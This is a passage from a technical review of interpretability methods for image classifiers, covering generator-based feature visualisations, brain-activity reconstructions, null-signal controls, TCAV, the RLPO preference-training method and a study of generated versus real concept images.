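These are worst-case results. For every unit a viewer reads correctly, there could be another with the same visualisation that the viewer would read wrongly. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces the second kind. The row for trained networks does not settle this, because "trained" there covers any network that would best fit some conceivable dataset. The theorems are therefore compatible with people's above-chance accuracy with synthetic images. People assume, for instance, that a unit which responds to one wheel will respond to similar wheels, and such assumptions may hold for many real units.

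Geirhos and colleagues point out that the argument also extends to dataset examples, since two functions can agree on their top five or ten inputs and differ on nearby ones. The theorems therefore give no reason to prefer photographs to synthetic images, but they are a reason to find out more about the function. One small experiment suggests that people predict a unit's responses better when its function is simpler. For 84 units of InceptionV1, Geirhos and colleagues started from strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned during optimisation. People had been better at predicting the responses of units whose gradient turned less over the first steps (a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and human accuracy). A second measure, the distance of the whole path from a straight line, was not related to accuracy (0.02), so the researchers treat the finding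 as very preliminary.

### Which details did the unit determine?

Geirhos and colleagues describe a case that their layer-by-layer test would miss. In the training photographs, all cows stand on grass. A unit responds to the grass and ignores the cows, and its visualisation shows realistic cows on grass. The image passes the test easily because the network processes it much like a photograph, but a viewer would probably conclude that the unit detects cows.

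An experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows how much of an image can change while the unit's activation stays about the same. Their sampler, EnergyDPS, steers a diffusion model with the activation s(x) of an SAE feature. For this experiment they added a second term f(x), which measures how well the image matches a fixed text prompt according to CLIP. The target distribution becomes

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βs(x) + ηf(x)),

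where η sets the strength of the text term. They show four images with text scores of 4.2, 10.1, 31.3 and 40.8. The feature's activations were 16.8, 16.7, 17.7 and 16.1, so they barely moved, but the subject of the images changed greatly. A viewer who saw only the first image and a viewer who saw only the last would probably give the feature different names, and the activation would support both.

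Zhou and colleagues use this result to argue against adding outside goals, such as a class score or a text prompt, when explaining an internal feature. They also prove that requiring a better text match than the feature's own images have, while keeping the average activation fixed, must move the images away from the distribution that the feature alone would produce. Four images for one feature cannot show how common such large changes are, but they do show that matching activations, which Zhou and colleagues use to compare methods fairly, does not establish that the visible content comes from the feature.

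The generator's biases enter the formula in the same way as the text term. Suppose unit 217 has an activation of 6 for a bicycle wheel in a street and also for one in a workshop, and the generator produces nine bicycles in streets for each one in a workshop. Steering by the unit multiplies both probabilities by exp(6β), so stronger steering can produce more wheels, but the ratio stays at nine to one however large β becomes. A text term that is 4.4 higher for workshops would multiply their probability relative to streets by about 81 and reverse the ratio to one to nine. A viewer who sees mostly streets, or mostly workshops, cannot tell that the unit responds equally to both.

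### What brain scans reveal about strong generators

Nobody has a correct image to compare with the one generated for a unit. Researchers who reconstruct pictures from brain activity can make this comparison, because they know which picture each person saw. The person views it in an fMRI scanner, which records signals from thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels. A trained model translates these signals into features, such as CLIP's summary of a picture, and a generator turns the features into an image. This method closely resembles decoding a layer's activations back into a picture.

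*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) re-examined two methods that use text-to-image diffusion models to reconstruct pictures from brain activity. On the dataset they were developed for, the better method captured most of the layout and meaning of the pictures. On a second dataset, whose test pictures share no categories with its training pictures, both methods produced realistic images that were often badly wrong. They rendered even simple geometric shapes as realistic scenes or objects. An older method, which adjusts an image until its features inside a network match those decoded from brain activity, gave less polished but more faithful results on both datasets.

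To test one of the methods, Shirakawa and colleagues then shuffled each voxel's values across the test pictures, so that the brain data no longer had any connection with what the person had seen. They generated five images for each picture and used an automatic measure to choose the one most similar to the original. Some of the chosen images still looked like convincing reconstructions. The method's developers had selected images the same way when presenting their results.

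The selection matters a lot because it uses the correct answer. It works because the dataset covers only about 40 kinds of scene, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis, so a few attempts will sometimes include one that is close to the target. Someone who makes twenty images for unit 217 and publishes the one that best fits the label "wheel" takes a similar risk.

In another test, the recovery check, the generator receives the true features of the original picture, as if they had been decoded perfectly from brain activity. The two diffusion-based methods still produced pictures with the right kind of content but a different appearance, so some of the wrong details come from the features and the generator, and better brain data would not remove them. Neukirch and colleagues ran a related test on decoders of network activations. They fed the decoded images back into the classifier and found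 only moderate agreement.

*BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how little brain data one such method needs. The signals from about 14,000 voxels were forced through a bottleneck of 50 numbers before reconstruction. The method still kept between 75% and 100% of its original score, depending on the measure of image similarity. These percentages somewhat overstate how much the bottleneck preserves, because images generated from random noise already score well. Fifty numbers can carry a good deal of information about a picture, but the finished images contain far more detail than those numbers could specify, and the generator supplies the rest.

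Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, who both worked on the shuffling experiment, turn this into a general argument about evidence. The strength of a convincing image as evidence is the ratio

P(convincing | the image is right) / P(convincing | the image is wrong).

In their running example, a correct result looks convincing 90% of the time and an incorrect one 2% of the time, a ratio of 45. If a researcher makes 20 independent attempts and reports the best, the chance that at least one wrong result looks convincing rises to 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, and the ratio drops to 2.7. A better generator can lower the ratio similarly, even without selection, by making wrong images look as good as right ones.

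Kamitani and Shirakawa also argue that polishing an image after the measurement cannot add information about the target. For unit 217, a sharper street scene contains no more information about the unit than the steering signal put there. Polishing can still make information easier to see, for instance by turning a murky pattern into a recognisable spoke. Preferring clear images is therefore not a mistake in itself, but an image's clarity is not evidence that it represents the unit correctly.

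### The null-signal control

To find out how much of an image's success depends on the signal, one can run the whole procedure again with the wrong signal. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, combine earlier versions of this null-signal control into one measure. The researcher keeps the trained translator, the generator, its random starting noise and the number of attempts exactly as they were, and replaces the brain activity with activity from another trial. The dependence on the signal is then

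D = (average score with the right signal) − (average score with the wrong signal),

which one can divide by the amount by which the original score exceeds chance.

Suppose a judge matches reconstructions to the right picture 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the reconstructions are made from brain activity recorded while the person saw a different picture, of any category, the judge is right 55% of the time. D is 25 points, or 83% of the 30 points above chance, so the reconstructions depend on the brain data. If the different picture must come from the same category, such as another giraffe, the judge is right 72% of the time and D falls to 8 points, or 27%. Most of the success above chance therefore came from getting the category right rather than from details of the particular picture.

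Zhang and colleagues stress that nobody has yet validated the measure on independent data. Even a clearly positive D within a category would show only that the signal made some difference, without confirming each visible detail.

The same control is easy to apply to units. One could generate images for unit 217, then repeat the process from the same starting noise, steering with an unrelated unit instead. If streets appear just as often, they are not evidence about unit 217. A stricter version would steer with another unit that responds to bicycles, perhaps to their handlebars. If the two sets of images look alike and excite both units equally, they show the broad category but not what either unit responds to within it. Augustin and colleagues did something close to this with their four water units. Each unit's images barely excited the other three, which is better evidence than realism that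 the images captured something specific.

Changing the generator also helps. A wheel that appears whether the generator learned from street photographs, museum catalogues or drawings probably comes from the unit, while a street that appears with only one of these generators probably does not. All the generators could still share a bias, such as drawing spokes inside every wheel, so a detail that appears with all of them may not come from the unit.

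### Are natural-looking images still worth having?

Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisations useful for exploring what a network represents, but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis. They also recommend combining them with dataset examples and other methods. For example, an optimised image with radiating lines can suggest that unit 217 might respond to halved oranges, and a researcher can then measure the unit's activation on photographs of oranges. The idea is useful even if the optimised image activates the unit through different paths in the network than natural images do.

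Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for keeping explanations close to natural images. First, people can inspect such images directly, without learning to read an unfamiliar kind of pattern. Second, the networks being studied learned from natural images, so showing a feature's effect in that form should lose little of what the feature represents, whereas describing it in text could lose anything that is hard to put into words.

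The case for using a diffusion model is strongest when studying how a unit behaves on ordinary photographs. The model discourages the fine patterns that let an optimised image produce a high activation in an unusual way. It cannot rule them out, because steering can still add changes too slight to see. It also adds grass, streets and riders, which make the unit's own contribution hard to identify. When a researcher is studying failures on unusual inputs, a preference for natural images may exclude the evidence they need.

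It is still unclear whether newer methods do better on the layer-by-layer test. Fel and colleagues found that MACO's images lie closer to photographs inside the network than images from the 2017 recipe do, but this is a different measurement from following both through every layer and comparing them with the two baselines. VITAL optimises its images to match the activations of reference photographs in several layers, so a good result would partly reflect that objective. There appears to be no published result of the test for a diffusion-based method such as EnergyDPS. Such a method might well score highly, but some of the similarity to photographs could come from the scenery. If it generated a bicycle in a street, the network would process the tarmac, houses and sky much as it does in photographs of bicycles, even if unit 217 responded only to the wheel.

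## How can preference training make an image generator show what a classifier uses?

Preference-based training, unlike EnergyDPS, changes the generator's weights. Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2025), in *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning*, used it to look for what a classifier relies on to recognise a class such as "zebra". Their method, RLPO (reinforcement learning-based preference optimisation), uses the TCAV score to compare two sets of images without human help.

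### From a set of pictures to a TCAV score

TCAV stands for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, designed it for people who already have a question about a classifier, such as whether stripes matter to it when it recognises zebras. They collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then record one layer's activations a(x) for each picture. A simple linear classifier learns weights v and an offset b so that

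v · a(x) + b

is positive for the striped pictures and negative for the random ones. The weights v, rescaled to length 1, are the concept activation vector (CAV). It points straight across the boundary between the two sets, towards the striped side.

The next step measures whether moving a zebra photograph's activations along the CAV would raise the classifier's raw score for "zebra". If h is the function that turns the layer's activations into that score, the sensitivity for a photograph x is

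S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(a(x) + εv) − h(a(x))] / ε = ∇h(a(x)) · v.

In a layer with only two units, suppose the CAV is (0.8, 0.6) and the gradient for one photograph is (0.5, −0.2). Then S(x) = 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, so a tiny step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which this happens:

TCAV = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs).

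If the derivative is positive for 41 of 50 photographs, the score is 0.82. *α-TCAV* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, in which values near 1 mean that the concept mostly has a positive influence, values near 0.5 a neutral one and values near 0 a negative one. The score would still be 0.82 if those 41 derivatives were 0.001 and the other nine were −5, although a small step along the CAV would then lower the zebra score on average. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that only the sign of each derivative counts, and mention that one could use the magnitudes instead.

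Even a random set of pictures produces a CAV, so Kim and colleagues typically train 500 CAVs for a concept, each with different random pictures, and keep the concept only if the scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed the concept "dotted" even though it had a high score for zebras.

The TCAV paper also tests the method on networks where it was possible to find out what they had learned to use. Four networks were trained on photographs with a word, such as "cab", written at the bottom, and the word was correct more often for some networks than for others. Each network was then tested on photographs without words. A network that still recognised cucumbers must have learned to look at the cucumber. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely followed these results, which is good evidence for the method when a person has chosen the concept images.

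*Cause and Effect* (2021), however, describes a counterexample from a similar experiment with cats, dogs and captions. The derivative of the "dog" score along the direction for the caption "cat" was positive on every image, which would give a TCAV score of 1, even though that caption contradicts the class. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) reports that the score also depends on the rather arbitrary choice of random pictures, and *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that the score's direction can differ between layers of the same network.

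### Finding concepts without guessing them

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of. Using 30 pictures per concept, Kim and colleagues found that arms mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. But Mordvintsev and colleagues had already published optimised images of dumbbells with arms attached. Without those images, a researcher might have tested metal, gym floors and round shapes and never considered arms.

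Several methods avoid the guesswork by taking concepts from photographs of the class. ACE cuts the photographs into segments of several sizes, groups similar segments and computes a TCAV score for each group. Explain Any Concept (EAC) uses a newer segmentation model. CRAFT and Lens find components that recur in the network's activations and illustrate them with pieces of the photographs. Taparia and colleagues object that, for zebras, such methods tend to return a patch of zebra. The patch combines stripes, fur and strong contrast, so it doesn't show which of them matters. A generator can draw striped shirts and awnings, which would separate the stripes from the fur. The advantage of a patch is that it certainly shows something that occurs in photographs of zebras.

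Taparia and colleagues also offer a theorem that generated concepts cover at least as many of the network's own concepts as hand-picked or cut-out ones do. The proof assumes that the generated concepts include all the others, so the conclusion follows immediately. The theorem doesn't show how much a search of limited length will find.

### How RLPO trains the generator

RLPO starts its search by cutting photographs of the class into patches and asking BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, seven questions about each patch's pattern, colours, background, textures and shape. RLPO then removes filler words and near-duplicates from the answers, sorts the remaining words by how well they match the class photographs, and keeps the top 20 as seed prompts.

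These words strongly affect the search. When Taparia and colleagues used random strings of characters as prompts, the search took very long and mostly ended in random images. Because the seed prompts come from class photographs, RLPO still partly shares the limitation of the methods that cut concepts out. The sorting step may also discard cues that seem unrelated to the class, such as a photographer's watermark, even though these are often the cues an engineer most needs to find.

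The generator is Stable Diffusion 1.5. A second network, called a deep Q-network, decides which seed prompt to use at each step. The loop runs as follows:

1. The Q-network looks at the preferred images from the previous step and picks one of the 20 prompts.
2. Stable Diffusion draws ten images for the prompt, and the program divides them at random into two groups of five.
3. The program trains a CAV for each group and computes its TCAV score on photographs of the class.
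4. If neither score exceeds 0.7, the program marks the group with the higher score as preferred and adjusts the generator's weights to make images like those more probable. If either score exceeds 0.7, it leaves the generator alone.
5. The Q-network receives a reward of ξ times the higher score. The factor ξ starts at 0.1, rises as training continues, and is 1 once a score exceeds 0.7.

If the higher score is 0.6 on an early step, the reward is only 0.06. A score of 0.8 earns the full 0.8. The Q-network learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from choosing prompt a when the latest preferred images are s. Its training target is

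r + 0.99 · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new set of preferred images and the maximum runs over all 20 prompts. A prompt with a poor score today can therefore still have a high estimated value if it usually leads to good ones later.

Taparia and colleagues illustrate this in their conference slides with four prompts for "zebra". "Stripes" gets a high reward, "mud" and "running" get moderate ones, and "square" gets none. The generator draws random stripes at first, and by step 6 these have become zebra stripes.

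### What the weight update does

Retraining all of Stable Diffusion at every step would be slow, so RLPO uses low-rank adaptation. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and learns two thin matrices, a and b, whose product it adds to W. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a full update would change a million numbers. RLPO uses rank 8, so a is 1,000 by 8 and b is 8 by 1,000, for a total of 16,000 numbers.

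The loss comes from Diffusion-DPO, a method that Wallace and colleagues developed to fit image generators to people's preferences. It takes one image from the preferred group and one from the other group, adds random noise to both, and measures how well the generator predicts that noise before and after the update. Let e⁺ be the squared error for the preferred image and e⁻ the squared error for the other one. The loss is

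L = −E[ log σ( −B · [ (e⁺_new − e⁺_old) − (e⁻_new − e⁻_old) ] ) ],

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, B is a positive constant in practice, and E averages over images, noise and noise levels.

Before any update, the new and old errors are equal, so the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose an update lowers the error for the preferred image from 0.20 to 0.18 and raises the error for the other from 0.20 to 0.21. The bracket is now −0.03. With B = 100, σ(3) is about 0.95 and the loss falls to about 0.05. A generator that predicts an image's noise more accurately is more likely to draw similar images, so training moves it towards the preferred group. The bracket would also be −0.03 if the error rose by 0.01 for the preferred image and 0.04 for the other, so the loss can fall while the generator gets worse at both images.

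Unlike DiG-IN and DEXTER, this scheme never passes the classifier's gradient to the generator, which learns only which group won. With 50 zebra photographs, a change of sign for one photograph moves the TCAV score by 0.02 and can decide the winner. The update doesn't depend on the margin, so such a win counts as much as one by 0.9 to 0.1. The two groups are also a random split of images that the same generator made from the same prompt, so many of the differences between them will be due to chance. Over many steps these differences may cancel out and leave a real trend, but any quirk that reliably improves the score will also accumulate.

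The 0.7 threshold is meant to stop training before the generator simply draws the class. With the seed prompt "zoo" and the class "tiger", the images looked more like an animal by step 10, had stripes by step 20 and a tiger's colours by step 30, and ended as tigers. The classifier's label for them changed from "oxcart" to "tiger". Taparia and colleagues present the stages as explanations at different levels of abstraction, from a four-legged animal with orange fur to one with stripes and whiskers. They acknowledge that they can't choose a threshold that gives a particular level. The final images are almost useless as an explanation, because we already know that a tiger classifier responds to tigers. The intermediate images might show partly formed tigers instead of more general concepts.

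### Who should choose the better group?

Taparia and colleagues tried two other judges. In one version, eight computer science students gave live feedback. In another, a GPT-4 model rated how well each group explained the class through the given concept, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Judge | Does the choice depend on the classifier? | Memory needed for feedback | Execution time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight students | No | None | 180 ± 30 s |
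| GPT-4 | No | Over 10 GB | 72 ± 1.2 s |
| TCAV score | Yes | Under 1 GB | 56 ± 0.7 s |

The second column contains the best argument for TCAV. Students and GPT-4 can judge whether pictures of stripes suit the idea of a zebra, but they would give the same answer for every zebra classifier, including one that recognises zebras by the grass. TCAV's advantage follows from its design, so no experiment was needed to show it. The comparison does not measure whether the three versions' images differ in how accurately they show what the classifier uses.

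A separate test, with the preference updates switched off, compared the Q-network with simpler rules that pick the prompt that seems best 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The Q-network did best on three measures, including entropy (2.80 against at most 2.40). But spreading choices evenly over the 20 prompts gives the best possible result on all three, so a program that went through the list in order would achieve it. In a more relevant comparison, Taparia and colleagues trained on every prompt in turn for the same total time. The images for "stripes" were visibly worse than with the Q-network, though this is only one example.

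### What does a score of 1.0 establish?

In the main comparison, Taparia and colleagues measured how closely the concept images resemble photographs of the class. They converted the images into lists of numbers with CLIP and with ResNet50 and computed the cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. For methods with three concepts, the table gives the range of their average similarities.

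| Method | TCAV score | Similarity in CLIP | Similarity in ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAC | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Lens | 1.0 | 0.69–0.77 | 0.42–0.50 |
| CRAFT | 1.0 | 0.72–0.76 | 0.44–0.57 |
| RLPO | 1.0 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.02–0.04 |

RLPO's images are clearly less like the class photographs, which Taparia and colleagues take as a sign that the concepts are new. But irrelevant images, such as teapots for the zebra class, would probably also have low similarity. The only evidence in the table that RLPO's images relate to the classifier is the TCAV score, which is the same for every method and is what RLPO trained the generator to increase.

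If a step towards the generated pictures raises the zebra score for every photograph, that is still a fact about the classifier, however the pictures were made. But the five pictures share many features, and a viewer can't tell which feature determines the CAV's direction. It could be the stripes, the lighting or a faint texture that the generator learned to add because it helped to win comparisons. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) shows that generated and real images of the same concept can get different TCAV scores, so the CAV could even reflect something typical of synthetic pictures.

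A score of 1.0 is also easier to reach than it looks in some layers. Taparia and colleagues measured TCAV at the classification layer of two transformers, and for InceptionV3 at the last block before the network averages over positions and computes the class scores. From these points on, the raw score for a class is just a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Its gradient is therefore the same for every photograph, and so is the sign of S(x). For any single CAV, the TCAV score can then only be 0 or 1. An irrelevant direction would have roughly an even chance of scoring 1, and out of ten such directions at least one almost certainly would. (If one differentiates the probability of the class instead of its raw score, values in between are possible.)

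One of their own results fits this explanation. At the corresponding layer of ResNet50, the concept "dots" averaged a score of 0.60 over five runs with a standard deviation of 0.54, as three scores of 1 and two of 0 would produce. In response, they changed how they train the CAV, and all five runs then gave 0. CAVs can also understate a concept's influence. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) tested three networks that depended on a concept, so the ideal score for each was 0 or 1, but ordinary CAVs gave less extreme scores for two of them.

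Most of Taparia and colleagues' main results come from GoogLeNet, which has more nonlinear layers after the point where they measured it, so its scores can take any value. Yet Kim and colleagues' original pictures of stripes scored 1.00 and their pictures of dots scored 0.00. Extreme scores are evidently common, and comparing methods that all reach 1.0 cannot show which explains the classifier best.

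### The deletion test

Taparia and colleagues' main check that doesn't rely on TCAV removes a concept from photographs of the class and measures how the classifier's accuracy changes. They gave the generated pictures to CLIPSeg, a model that marks the parts of a photograph resembling a given picture. For the zebra class, CLIPSeg matched "stripes" to the zebra, "running" to trees in the background and "mud" to grass and soil. They then deleted the marked areas step by step and plotted the accuracy at each step. If a concept matters, accuracy should fall early, leaving a small area under the curve.

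A workshop version of the paper by Taparia and colleagues gives the three areas as 1.265, 2.525 and 2.905. In the text of both versions, the largest area belongs to "stripes", the most important concept, and the smallest to "mud". That would mean deleting the zebra's stripes harmed accuracy least. But according to the conference version's caption, lower values are better, so the order in the text is probably reversed, with 1.265 belonging to "stripes".

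On that reading, the test agrees with the TCAV ranking, but deleting everything that resembles stripes removes most of the zebra. Any classifier that uses the animal at all would do worse after that than after losing some grass. Pictures of fur, horses or zebras could produce the same curve. CLIPSeg also selects the areas that match the pictures, and it may do so using features that the classifier doesn't use. A more informative test would change the stripes but keep the animal, for example by editing the coat to plain brown, and compare the effect with that of an equally large edit elsewhere.

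### When people don't recognise the concept

Taparia and colleagues cite a survey of 50 people as evidence that RLPO can find concepts people wouldn't think of. Each person saw ten photographs, each with one concept from RLPO and one from a method that takes concepts from class photographs. They could select either, both or neither as something the network might have learned. The results list n = 260 for laypeople and n = 240 for experts, who were computer science graduates familiar with AI. These add up to 500, so they must count answers, ten from each person. The experts' percentages don't fit 240 answers but do fit 220 exactly (144 of 220 is 65.45%), so the answers from two experts may be missing.

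| | Laypeople | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Did not select the concept from class photographs | 6.54% | 10.45% |
| Did not select the RLPO concept | 91.54% | 65.45% |

Taparia and colleagues call these percentages the "exploration gap" and define it as 1 minus accuracy. They conclude that most people can identify only a small part of what the network has learned. However, the RLPO concept is a correct answer only if the network uses it, which the survey can't establish. If the generator had produced meaningless pictures with high TCAV scores, people would have rejected those too, and the gap would have been just as large. The instructions also told participants that no single answer was correct.

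The pictures for the concept called "running" show trees, and it is hard to tell whether the classifier uses them. The name appears to come from the seed prompt, and a viewer who takes it as a description would conclude that the classifier responds to movement. Perhaps the classifier associates zebras with the trees behind them, and training therefore led the generator away from running animals. In that case RLPO has found a real dependence on the background, but the concept's name is misleading. Alternatively, Stable Diffusion may tend to put trees into outdoor scenes with running animals, and the trees could be scenery that happened to be in the winning pictures.

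A null-signal control could run RLPO with the scores for "police van" instead of "zebra". If the pictures for "running" again filled with trees, the trees would not be evidence of how the classifier recognizes zebras. A second control could use a classifier with random weights. The share of pictures that pass 0.7 would then show how often the procedure finds "concepts" in a network that has learned nothing. A researcher could also measure whether real photographs of trees without animals raise the zebra score.

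The study of 19 machine learning engineers has a similar gap. They saw the three zebra concepts without being told that all three were supposed to be real, and chose the ones they considered relevant. All of them chose "stripes", some chose "mud", and most missed "running". Afterwards they saw which parts of a photograph matched each concept. Eighteen of the 19 agreed that this helped them understand the network better, and 16 said it gave them new insights. The engineers never had to predict what the network would do, so the study shows that they found the explanation useful but not that it was right. Kim and colleagues' test of saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a classifier's output, shows that such impressions can mislead. Fifty crowd workers used the maps to judge whether the picture or its caption mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, and they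 were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones.

### Using the concepts to change or audit a classifier

RLPO found three prompts for GoogLeNet's "tiger" class: "orange black and white" and "orange and black", both scoring 0.66, and "blurry image", scoring 0.62. Taparia and colleagues interpreted the first two as describing the tiger and the third as describing the background. All three scores are below the 0.7 that the paper's definition of an explanation requires. They then trained the classifier further on 100 generated images of tigers, chosen to emphasise the colours. When they ran RLPO again, both colour prompts scored 1.0 and a new prompt, "whiskers", appeared.

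They conclude that the classifier now looks only at the tiger. But TCAV scores are not shares of a fixed total, so a higher score for the colours does not imply a lower one for the background. A rise from 0.66 to 1.0 means only that the derivative is now also positive for the remaining third of the photographs, possibly by a tiny amount. Measuring the classifier's accuracy on images of tigers against unusual backgrounds would test the conclusion directly.

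In the hair-colour case, the network had learned to separate blonde people from everyone else using CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. RLPO generated pictures for a gender concept, and the female faces had a higher TCAV score than the male ones. Taparia and colleagues interpret this as a way to detect bias. They also report that RLPO starts to combine simpler concepts, such as long hair and blonde hair, when they train it on a broad concept such as gender.

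That observation weakens the evidence for bias. A generator that earns a higher score by drawing blonde women will draw more of them, and the CAV for "female" will then partly be a CAV for "blonde". Even a classifier that used only hair colour would give such pictures a high score. To isolate gender, one could compare female and male faces with the same hair colour and length, and keep both fixed while the generator trains. RLPO may still have been useful, because an engineer who sees the female faces turn blonde has a reason to run that test.

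The method can also be applied to text. For a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, Taparia and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion with a language model that proposes synonyms for the words in a review. They then used the synonyms' TCAV scores to show which words mattered.

### Limits and later work

Taparia and colleagues say that RLPO can't explain a decision in real time, because it has to generate images, train the Q-network and adjust the generator for every class. They also say that the pictures can be unrelated to the classifier's field, so for a network that reads medical scans, RLPO might produce pictures that have nothing to do with medicine if they excite the network. They attribute this to the method's aim of revealing whatever the network has learned, and propose combining the TCAV score with the preferences of experts in the field. That would keep the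 pictures relevant for a doctor, but it could also hide a flaw in the network, such as a response to the label on a scanner.

No one appears to have independently replicated RLPO yet. The closest later work is *S²COPE* (2026), which also trains a concept generator on preference pairs but derives the scores from unlabelled images. It is designed to propose readable concepts for images rather than to explain an existing classifier, so its results can't establish whether RLPO's pictures are faithful.

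## Can generated concept images stand in for real ones?

RLPO computes TCAV scores from generated images, so its results depend on whether a CAV from generated stripes points the same way as a CAV from photographs of stripes. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Politecnico di Milano, May 2026) tests this on 41 concepts: 13 textures such as "striped", 10 materials such as glass, 10 ImageNet categories such as "cloister", and 8 concepts such as "cast iron" with photographs collected through search engines. The dataset has 3,860 photographs, between 50 and 120 per concept. Three generators (Flux 1.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-Image-1) each produced 200 images of every concept.

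The team compared CAVs in two late layers of each of four classifiers: VGG-16, ResNet-50-V2, Inception-V3 and ConvNeXt. They computed each CAV by subtraction,

v = (average activations of the concept images) − (average activations of random images),

which is simpler than training a linear classifier. Most of their results use Visual-TCAV, a variant that measures how much a concept contributes to the class score instead of counting positive derivatives.

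### Do the directions agree?

The first test measured the cosine similarity between the real and the generated CAV for each concept. The similarity averaged 0.54 for Flux and GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 for each. Cast iron did worst, with similarities between 0.16 and 0.31. Glass, plastic and stone stayed below 0.6 with every generator, while "honeycombed" and "steeple" stayed above 0.7. Some concepts scored much lower with one generator than with the others. "Cloister" scored 0.39 with GPT-Image-1 but 0.85 and 0.89 with the other two, and "chequered" scored 0.22 with Flux but 0.59 and 0.66 with the others.

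An experiment in *Probing the Probes* gives a rough idea of what such numbers mean. It trained CAVs on photographs that did not contain the concept but that an ordinary CAV had mistaken for examples of it. These CAVs still recognised the concept 74% of the time, against 81% for ordinary ones, and their cosine similarity to the ordinary CAVs averaged 0.62. For comparison, the similarity between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet" was 0.44. So a CAV trained on generated images seems to be about as close to the real CAV as one trained on photographs without the concept. The comparison is loose because the experiment used the ordinary CAV to pick the misleading photographs, which raises the 0.62, and because the two studies computed their CAVs differently.

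The Milan study also doesn't compare two independent collections of real photographs. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, cite earlier evidence that such collections can produce quite different CAVs for the same concept. Part of the gap could therefore come from using a different collection of images rather than from using generated ones.

The second test measured consistency by computing a CAV from each of two non-overlapping subsets of the same image set and comparing the two. CAVs from larger subsets agreed more closely, and at every subset size those from generated images agreed more closely than those from photographs. The generated images were also more similar to one another in CLIP, with an average similarity of 0.86 for Flux, 0.88 for Stable Diffusion and 0.91 for GPT-Image-1, against 0.74 for photographs. The team concludes that the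 generators miss much of the variety of real concepts. Uniform images are not necessarily worse, since a photograph of stripes may also contain a sofa and a window. But together with the first test, the result means that generated CAVs need fewer images to settle on a direction that differs from the real one, so a check of consistency alone would favor the generated images over the photographs.

### Do the explanations change?

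For the third test, the team paired each concept with a class, such as "striped" with "zebra", and measured the concept's importance for that class. Replacing photographs with generated images changed the importance score by about 0.04 on average for all three generators, which is not negligible because most of the scores are below 0.2. The score for "spotted" and the class "dalmatian" fell from 0.171 with photographs to between 0.018 and 0.032 with generated images. The score for "guitarist" and "electric guitar" changed much less, from 0.149 with photographs to between 0.089 and 0.167 with generated images.

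The team also computed ordinary TCAV scores and averaged them over the four classifiers and both layers. The table shows three concepts whose scores shifted sharply and one whose score was stable.

| Concept and class | Photographs | Flux | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted, dalmatian | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Leopard print, leopard | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
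| Woven, overskirt | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Steeple, church | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Spots appear to matter a great deal for recognising a dalmatian when the concept images are photographs, but they appear to have little effect, or a slightly negative one, when the images come from GPT-Image-1 or Stable Diffusion. No generator matched the photographs on all three of the difficult concepts.

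In the fourth test, GPT-Image-1 edited the class photographs to remove the concept, such as the roundness of a golf ball. This should lower the concept's importance, which fell by an average of 0.031 with CAVs from photographs, 0.016 with those from Flux and Stable Diffusion, and 0.013 with those from GPT-Image-1. The edits seem to have worked, since the classifier's confidence in the class tended to fall most where the importance measured with CAVs from photographs fell most (a rank correlation of 0.66).

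The smaller fall is weaker evidence than it seems. Generated images usually gave a concept less importance at the start, so its importance had less room to fall, and comparing percentages would be fairer. The edited photographs were also made with an image generator. If this made them look more like the generated concept images, the resemblance could have hidden part of the fall.

GPT-Image-1 ranked last on all four tests, although Flux nearly tied with it on the first. The Milan team notes that GPT-Image-1 follows instructions precisely but often repeats the same styles.

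### How a style becomes part of a CAV

Suppose a layer has only two units. The first responds to stripes and the second to vivid, evenly lit surfaces. Photographs of stripes raise the average activations by (2, 0) compared with random photographs. A generator produces equally good stripes but makes every picture vivid and evenly lit, so its images raise the averages by (2, 1.5). Rescaling these differences to length 1 gives a CAV of (1, 0) for the real photographs and (0.8, 0.6) for the generated images.

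Suppose the gradient of the zebra score for a zebra photograph is (0.3, −0.4), so that stripes raise the score and vividness lowers it. The real CAV gives a derivative of 0.3. The generated CAV gives 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0, so the stripes seem to make no difference. With a stronger style and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8), the derivative is −0.14, and the stripes seem to lower the zebra score. Generating more pictures only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong direction. A person looking at the pictures would not notice the problem, because they do show stripes.

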